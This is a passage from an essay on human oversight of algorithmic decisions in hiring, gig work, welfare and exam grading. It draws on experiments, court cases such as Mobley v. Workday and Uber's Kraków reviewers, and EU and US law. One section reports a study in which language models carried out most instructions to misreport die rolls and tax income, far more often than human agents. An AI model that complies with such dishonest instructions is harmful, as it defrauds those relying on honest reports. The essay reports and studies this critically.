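In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this on 528 Americans recruited online. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the researchers made sure these four were about equally qualified. The fifth man's CV was for a different occupation, and was included to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. Names and student societies indicated each man's race. Participants first chose without help, and then with recommendations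 they believed came from an AI system.

Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were equally biased, to within the margin of error. When the system recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates about 90% of the time, compared with about 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Agreement was not quite complete, which suggests that a few participants noticed the bias and resisted it. Participants who called the recommendations low in quality still shifted a long way towards them in some conditions, and experience of hiring made no detectable difference.

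The task made it hard for participants to do better. Because the four serious candidates were equally good, participants had no reason to object to any single recommendation. They could have seen the bias only by noticing a pattern in the system's preferences, and each person saw just three sets of recommendations. They also lost nothing by following the system. A recruiter who sees hundreds of lists has more chance to spot a pattern, although recruiters under pressure may not look for one. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes the senior author, Aylin Caliskan, as saying that real hiring data are almost impossible to get.

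These participants showed little bias of their own, which is odd because employers in the field do show it. They may have been unusually fair, or they may have guessed from the "Black Student Association" on some of the CVs that the study had something to do with race. Either way, they chose fairly by themselves and stopped doing so when the software gave them biased advice, so human review didn't act as a safeguard here.

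#### Professionals who had a warning

In a bigger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The results of one of the chosen applicants determined what the professional earned, so a bad choice could cost them a little money.

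All the professionals saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. A third of them decided without AI grades. Another third also saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

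The warning did not change how much people relied on the system. The professionals gave the generic, discriminatory system as much weight as the fair one, but they gave neither much weight. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This limited reliance still changed who got the job or loan. Professionals who decided alone had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not remove nationality bias.

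So a system's bias can affect decisions even when reviewers don't simply approve its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to the algorithm, yet their decisions moved toward its recommendations. The professionals' own preferences for one sex or nationality also affected their choices, but about equally whichever system they used, and no more than when they worked alone. This differs from selective adherence, in which advice has more effect when it fits a person's prejudice.

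The employers gained nothing from this arrangement. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by following either system every time, but they followed the systems so loosely that they earned no more with them than without. The generic models were also more accurate in the researchers' tests, because gender and nationality helped to predict the results. A professional who ignored a generic model on principle would therefore have earned less than one who followed it.

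The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer. They expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. Findings from 13 volunteers can't be generalised to a whole profession, but their loyalty is what Haslam and Reicher would predict. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

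### Recruiters on a Danish job site

A study of real recruiters is more encouraging. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 possible candidates for each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has given them a list of 100 suggestions to start from, but they can skip it and search for themselves. Search results don't show names, photographs or gender.

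*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It compared women's and men's chances of selection by dividing a woman's chance by a man's, among everyone with a CV available at the time. A ratio of 1.0 means the chances are equal. At 0.8, a recruiter who contacts 10 in every 1,000 men contacts 8 in every 1,000 women.

| Who would get a message | Women's chance relative to men's |
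|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, with no recruiter involved (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| People whom recruiters found after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| People whom recruiters picked from the list | 0.79 |
| People whom the same recruiters then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

By this measure, the recruiters corrected the software. Those who worked from its list contacted a more balanced group than the list's top names would have provided, and the balance improved further when they also searched for themselves. It also improved as recruiters paid closer attention, since the candidates they contacted were more evenly divided than those they had only seen in the search results.

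The claim that recruiters and software together did best is less secure, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, partly based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The AI's suggestions were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70), so these jobs may have had more suitable women to begin with. The measure also compares women with all men in the database, qualified or not, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would look unfair to women even if every recruiter treated women and men equally. But even compared with men in the same occupation, women were less likely to hear from a recruiter in 85% of occupations, including childcare.

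It isn't clear how the recruiters reduced the bias. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming for variety, perhaps without realising it. Sympathy for women seems an unlikely explanation because the search results didn't show candidates' gender, though a full CV might reveal it. Careful reading may be enough to explain the result. The researchers also suspect that the software learned its bias from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs. If so, the company's recruiters caused the bias and later reduced it when they could no longer see those details.

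Women benefited in that more of them heard about jobs. Jobindex doesn't know whom its clients eventually hired, so it is unknown whether the women got the jobs or whether the employers did better. Candidates replied favourably about as often when the group contacted was more balanced, so the recruiters don't seem to have achieved balance by contacting uninterested people.

### Interviews by machine, decisions by people

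Coglianese proposed that software should decide and a person should listen. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested the reverse. The study, run with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions, covered about 70,000 applications for 48 entry-level customer service postings in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). It randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters then assessed the interview and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

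The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that with AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still there after 30 days by 17%. The last two figures are nearly the same, so new employees were about as likely to last a month whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. The firm had found more people who could do the job without lowering its standards. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to work less well. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* adds that the employers didn't have to dismiss more of the new employees.

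Applicants and employers both gained, at least in this setting. But technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, applicants found the voice less natural, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Applicants still rated the two kinds of interview similarly overall.

The likely explanation is what Kahneman and his co-authors call noise, or unwanted variation in judgement. When dozens of interviewers do the same job, one forgets to ask about night shifts and another talks too much, so the recruiter who decides can't tell whether the applicant or the interview was weak. In the latest version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI's main advantage is that it reduces this variation while adapting to what each applicant says.

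More people got jobs when the firm removed face-to-face contact, which counts against the view that compassion works through such contact. But the interviews were for call centre work and covered a fairly standard set of topics. A benefits interview is less predictable, and the important fact may be one that no interviewer has planned to ask about. The experiment also kept a human decision-maker throughout, so it can't show what would have happened without one. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports another field experiment, which did compare human and AI assessments and found several cognitive biases in the human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's.

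### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants who suspect that software has rejected them unfairly rarely have evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, so a recruiter probably did not give his application much thought.

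Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, arguing that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday says that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the main claims go ahead on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by giving it the job of rejecting applicants. She wrote that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned, so the group could be very large.

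Those rulings decided who could be sued and who could join, but not whether the software discriminates. Workday can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence. If the case reaches that stage, it could produce a record of how often a person at a real employer looked at an applicant whom the software had ranked low, which the experiments can't provide.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

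A court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, has examined what the company's reviewers did. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal because it suspected them of fraud. The drivers sued with the support of their union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They argued that software had in effect dismissed them, which would bring the decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

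Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialist risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated. It said two team members had to agree before the company closed an account. As described, this process is better than most human review because it involves trained staff, a second opinion and the power to say no. A district court accepted Uber's account in March 2021.

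In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that its employees really influenced decisions about drivers, or made clear what qualifications or knowledge those employees had. On the evidence before it, the court found that their part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". It ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers. That October, a lower court found that Uber still had not done so properly for two of them and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

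The appeal judges found that Uber had failed to prove its staff in Kraków had meaningfully reviewed the cases. They did not find that the staff were careless or that the drivers were innocent. A company in that position could offer simple evidence, such as how many flagged drivers its reviewers had cleared, how long they spent on each case, and what they looked at besides the flag. If two reviewers always agree with the software and with each other, only checking a sample of their cases would show whether they are excellent investigators working with an excellent system or are approving its choices without examining them.

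The drivers' union also complained that nobody in Kraków had heard the drivers' side before deciding. When the software flags a driver for possibly inventing trips, the driver may have an innocent explanation that isn't in the data. Even a conscientious reviewer can't learn it by reading only the data.

In a second ruling on the same day, the court held that the software's decisions about trips and fares could also affect drivers significantly, and that Uber had to explain how it made them. Uber could hardly have pointed to a reviewer for each of these decisions. A driver who gets slightly worse trips every day may lose as much over a year as one whose account Uber suspends for a few weeks, but there is no single moment when someone could have stepped in. Protecting drivers from that sort of harm would require people to examine the whole system.

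### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who find work through an app, such as drivers and couriers, whether or not they are legally employees. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end their account or contract, or any other decision that does them equal harm.

That rule alone wouldn't achieve much, since Uber said that two people had made its decisions. The directive's other requirements are more demanding. A platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and it may not dismiss or discipline staff for overriding them. Very few laws on human oversight protect the overseers, although fear of losing their jobs is an obvious reason for them to accept the system's decisions.

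A worker who loses an account must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can speak to a contact person about a decision and ask the platform to review it, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision broke the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated systems affect its workers, with their representatives taking part. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps such as changing the system or no longer using it.

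This combines review of single cases with oversight of the whole system, much as Gaube and colleagues recommend. It addresses many of the gaps in the Uber case, but it doesn't require a platform to hear the worker's side before closing the account. Two weeks is also a long time for a courier who depends on each week's pay from the app.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Until a country does so, the directive generally gives workers there no direct claim against a private company. A driver in a country that has missed the deadline must rely on the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did, and argue about whether the human review was real. The directive also leaves out most of the workforce. A warehouse worker whose employer uses software to measure speed isn't covered unless the job comes through a platform.

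### American state bills

In the United States, most private employees have no general right to a reason for dismissal, so a right to a reason from a human would be a bigger change there than in Europe. California came close in 2025, when its legislature passed SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill, which did not become law, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review the output and other information, such as a supervisor's assessment or the employee's work.

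Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He objected that it was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools, and he pointed to rules the state's privacy agency had already written. The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026.

The California privacy agency's regulations define when a human reviewer counts as involved in a decision. Employers who already use automated systems for significant decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about the system and generally let them opt out. An employer need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

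Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on hiring, discipline or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. The law doesn't require a human reviewer, and an employer can't defend a discriminatory system merely by pointing to the person who approved its output. That seems a sensible precaution after the experiments in Washington and Europe. But the law doesn't help someone whom software dismisses by mistake for reasons unrelated to discrimination, such as a warehouse worker whose scanner was broken, whereas SB 7 would have required a person to investigate.

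## Whether automation weakens the moral response to harm

The claim that compassion and moral judgement protect people from automated decisions assumes that people will feel guilt, anger and concern about a machine's decisions much as they would about their own or a colleague's. If automation weakens those feelings, an agency could keep all of its staff and still lose the protection. A law that makes a manager investigate before dismissing someone has the same weakness, since it relies on the manager still caring whether the dismissal is fair. Bauman thought that splitting office work into steps weakens these feelings, and psychologists have recently tested whether software does too.

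### People who hand over a task

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested participants' honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and, for each roll, earned the reported number in cents. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a program do it. The researchers varied how these participants instructed the program.

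| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Anyone who cheats by writing rules has to tell the program something like "if the die shows one, report six", while someone using the dial only has to ask for profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people cheat without thinking of themselves as cheats. The percentages were almost the same in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate.

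The 15% probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers. The stakes were also tiny, and any money gained by cheating came from a research budget. Still, the result is easy to apply to a welfare agency. A minister who would never sign a letter demanding $4,550 from Anna, who owes nothing, might happily approve a system whose stated aim is to recover as much money as possible.

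People can also get this kind of distance by delegating to other people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an older experiment in which people who had to share money through a human agent tended to pick the agents who gave least away. In the paper's own experiment, everyone in a group risked losing their money unless the group paid enough into a common fund, and people who delegated to a program cooperated more. Perhaps choosing a strategy in advance protects people from the temptation to hold back later. So delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, and much may depend on what the program lets them avoid saying.

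Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary English for either another person or a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, whether they were written for a person or a model. In a later version about declaring income for tax, participants asked machines to declare 83% of the income on average, slightly less than the 85% they asked people to declare.

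The recipients' behaviour differed much more than the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. This is good experimental evidence that reluctance to do wrong protects people. But the human agents had no boss and did not depend on the job for a living, so clerks may refuse less often.

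The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. The researchers could make even these models more honest, most effectively by adding a ban on the exact misdeed to the end of the participant's instructions: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". A general reminder about fairness had little effect on three of the four models. An organisation that wants its software to refuse therefore has to foresee the specific misconduct.

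### People who see the harm

Outside pressure ended Robodebt and exposed the Dutch scandal, and much of that pressure comes from anger. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, tested whether people get as angry when software discriminates as when a person does. In their study, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women as engineers because women got low ratings in the first screening of applications. Half read that a personnel specialist gave the ratings, and half that an algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm.

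Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than a person would be, and this statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. That makes sense because a program can't dislike women, but the lack of prejudice doesn't reduce the harm to the women it rejects.

The effect is probably real but modest, and people who score 61 out of 100 are still fairly angry. The researchers found no clear difference among their first 240 participants and then recruited more. Five further studies found the same effect for race, age and sex. The effect was weakest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, in the largest sample, which had about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population.

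Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold the company responsible, or legally liable, when its algorithm had discriminated. This may matter more than the drop in anger, because a jury would be more lenient towards a company that discriminates through software. Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, found a similar drop in the wish to punish, which they attributed to the belief that algorithms lack free will. The wish to punish was stronger when the algorithm seemed more human.

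People who feel less outrage at a machine's bad decisions don't necessarily approve of machines making them, as the human–AI fairness gap (the tendency to see AI judges as less fair than human ones) suggests. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) studied this gap further in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, which reports two experiments with 7,651 people. Someone can think a machine judge unfair and still be less angry when it judges badly, because there is nobody to suspect of malice.

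Explaining where an algorithm's bias came from may reduce people's outrage, but the evidence is mixed. Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, describes an experiment by Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder in which 310 people, mostly Swiss students, read about a bank that gave worse ratings to applicants with foreign-sounding names. Participants were less outraged at software than at an employee, and even less outraged at the software when they read that it had learned from decades of lending records, from a time when people with migration backgrounds earned less. If regulators require banks to explain their systems, the explanations could therefore serve as excuses. However, *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), an experiment about hiring with 716 people, found that explaining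 how algorithms learn from past human decisions made no difference to people's views. The contexts and wording differed, and two experiments aren't enough to say which result is more typical.

Most of these participants were reading about harm to other people. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied racial minorities, women and older people whose own group an algorithm had disadvantaged. Members of these groups reacted more strongly against the company when the algorithm seemed to sort people as a prejudiced person would, for example by using a postcode as a stand-in for race. So people whose group is disadvantaged seem to respond to how a system works, and may be less ready than onlookers to excuse it.

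### Whether people punish unfair machines

People who have been treated unfairly may also become less willing to stand up for others. Zhang, Kyung and colleagues tested this with pairs of games in *AI-induced indifference* (2025). In the first game, an AI or a human gave the participant an unfair share of money or work, and the participant could only accept it. In the second, the participant was in charge and could give up some of their own reward to punish a player who had been selfish.

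In all four experiments, people treated unfairly by an AI were less likely to punish the selfish player than people treated unfairly by a human. The gap ranged from 7 to 13 percentage points. In the largest experiment, with 1,004 people and real consequences, 64% punished after unfair treatment by an AI and 77% after unfair treatment by a human. Punishment was much less common in the first experiment (12% and 19%), probably because the later ones let participants reward a fair player at the same time. The gap was about the same a year before ChatGPT's release and a year after, so it doesn't seem to come from people being unfamiliar with AI.

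Zhang and colleagues think people blame an AI less, and so feel less need to see injustice punished. Their title suggests that the AI made people indifferent. But the two conditions could also differ because unfair humans made people more inclined to punish, while the AI had little effect either way.

Experiments by Eng and Yam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, suggest that automation does not weaken the moral response to harm. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the more than 6,000 participants became as angry at unfair machines as at unfair humans, and gave up their own money to punish machines as often as humans. In one study, people found punishing a machine less satisfying than punishing a human, but later studies only partly repeated that result. People felt more strongly that justice had been done if the machine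 sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in study design. Bigman's participants read about a company that had wronged other people, so they had to guess at a motive. Eng and Yam's participants had lost out themselves, and they could resent a mean offer without attributing it to prejudice. Zhang's participants had also lost out, but they couldn't retaliate against the AI, and the researchers measured how they later treated a human. People can punish a machine that cheated them and then be less concerned about the next selfish person they meet.

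Studies still disagree about how people respond to unfair treatment by an AI. In Zhang's experiments, people blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a human, but in Eng and Yam's they were just as angry. Blame and anger usually go together, though they aren't quite the same. Results may also depend on how a study handles the machine's winnings. Von Schenk and Klockmann (2024) compared different methods and found that people treat a machine better when they know a human will receive its money. Taking money from a program's owner is a very different act from taking it from a program nobody owns. More than 160 studies have examined cooperation with machines, and *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reports that they differ drastically in how they handle the winnings.

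Outside the laboratory, a claimant can't fine the software, so anger at an automated decision protects people only if it reaches those who can change the system, and it may not. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports an experiment in which people did not further penalise a partner for choosing to hand a decision to a language model. They behaved no less generously than when the model had taken over at random.

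### People whose judgement falls out of use

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that automation could slowly erode people's moral skills. Her 2015 paper on "moral deskilling" starts from Aristotle's view that people get good at moral judgement the way they get good at building or playing the lyre, by doing it repeatedly and learning from the results. A new caseworker, for example, doesn't yet know which hard-luck stories to believe or how to refuse someone kindly. After several hundred cases, she is better at both. If software takes over those cases, she never gets the practice, and her experienced colleagues gradually lose their skill.

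Vallor compares this to what happened to skilled machinists when factories automated their work. Society can manage without many machinists, but it needs moral skill everywhere, including in the people who supervise the software. She doesn't think the loss is inevitable, and says well-designed technology could improve people's moral skills instead. In a benefits office, for example, software could do the sums and leave staff more time for difficult cases.

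Maria Danielsen makes a related argument about a large German bank in *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the Workplace* (2023). She separates instrumental values, such as quantities that a program can calculate with, from "soft values" such as trust, responsibility and care. Bank staff used to advise customers and decide who got a loan. Then the bank introduced a system, which the researchers who studied it called CleverLoan, that made decisions staff could not change, only pass on to customers. The bank got the higher profits and fewer defaults it wanted, but employees told the researchers that they had lost skills and found the work less meaningful. Danielsen argues that they could no longer practise responsibility or care towards their customers, and that because emotions depend on values, they would eventually lose the feelings too.

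The interviews are decent evidence that staff lost banking skills and the opportunity to take responsibility, but weak evidence that anyone became less caring. An employee who tells a researcher that they hate informing customers that the software has rejected them evidently still cares. Staff whose jobs have lost status also have personal reasons to dislike the software.

Evidence for the loss of technical skill is much stronger. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at doctors who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% before it was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and something else may have changed at the clinics, but the skill was measurable and the decline was large. Research on airline pilots has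 found that those who rely on automation keep most of their manual flying skills but get worse at keeping track of where they are and what to do next.

No comparable study of moral skill seems to exist. It would need to measure how well officials spot an unjust result or respond to someone in distress, before their decisions are automated and again a few years later. The nearest evidence is that newer child protection workers follow a risk score more closely than colleagues who learned the job without one. That fits Vallor's argument, but it concerns judging risk rather than moral skill, and newer staff in any job tend to rely on the guidance they get.

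There is also reason to expect moral skill to last longer than skill at colonoscopy, because doctors practise colonoscopy only at work, while clerks also deal with unfairness and other people's troubles outside work. A clerk might still lose the narrower ability to recognise from a few lines on a form that a family is about to go hungry. Human reviewers need this ability, so the worry is reasonable, but at present it rests mostly on analogy.

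### The exam grades of 2020

Even so, English teenagers got very angry at a grading algorithm in 2020. The government had cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked the students in each subject from best to worst. Ofqual, the exams regulator, feared that teachers would be too generous, so for most classes its algorithm ignored the teachers' grades. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

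If the algorithm allowed a class two As, the top two students got them, and the third got a B however good she was. A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could be stuck with a grade that reflected earlier students' results. In very small classes, where past results are a poor guide, students kept the grades their teachers had given them. This benefited private schools, which have more small classes.

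Jon Coles, a former senior official at the education department, warned the education secretary in July that the algorithm's grades would be unreliable. The government went ahead, and on 13 August about 39% of grades came out lower than teachers had proposed. Students protested outside the department, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August the government gave in and let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. Scotland's government had given in over a similar system the week before.

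It took four days, while Robodebt ran for years despite complaints. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model helps explain why harm is so much easier to fight when it happens to many people at once. Suppose that 100 people have the same grievance. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, another if two are, and so on up to somebody who needs to see 99. All 100 end up protesting if they are in the same square on the same day, but only one does if they are spread over 100 towns or over four years.

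The students could also tell that something had gone wrong, because they could compare the result with a teacher's opinion and their classmates had the same complaint that morning. A person who gets a debt letter from a welfare agency sees only their own letter, and may assume they filled in a form wrongly and feel too ashamed to mention it. University places gave the students a deadline, which made the harm urgent for the government too.

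Visibility was only one reason the students' protest worked. The students had parents in every constituency, including well-off ones, and most voters sympathised with them. A remedy was ready because Ofqual already had the teachers' grades, and adopting them cost the Treasury fairly little. People on benefits have fewer powerful supporters, and refunding unlawful debts is expensive. A protest by the same number of benefit claimants might well have taken longer to work.

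The outrage experiments don't contradict what happened, either. Even if each person is somewhat less angry at an algorithm than at a human, an algorithm that hurts a few hundred thousand families at once still causes plenty of anger. The students could also direct that anger at someone in charge, and they shouted about the algorithm outside a minister's office. Later that month the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed "a mutant algorithm", which sounds like an attempt to benefit from the effect that Bigman and colleagues describe. The heads of Ofqual and of the education department's civil service both left their jobs.

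The protest was a crude way to correct errors because it overturned every downgrade, including those where a teacher had been too generous. The share of A-level entries awarded an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths, and some universities had more students than room. Nobody can say how many of the changes were right, because the exams never took place. But the students worst affected by the algorithm had no quick alternative, since an individual appeal could hardly have succeeded against a formula that was working as designed.

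Derek Mobley's rejections, by contrast, arrived one at a time from more than 100 companies. He and other applicants had no shared results day when they could compare rejections, and they began to come together only through a lawsuit.
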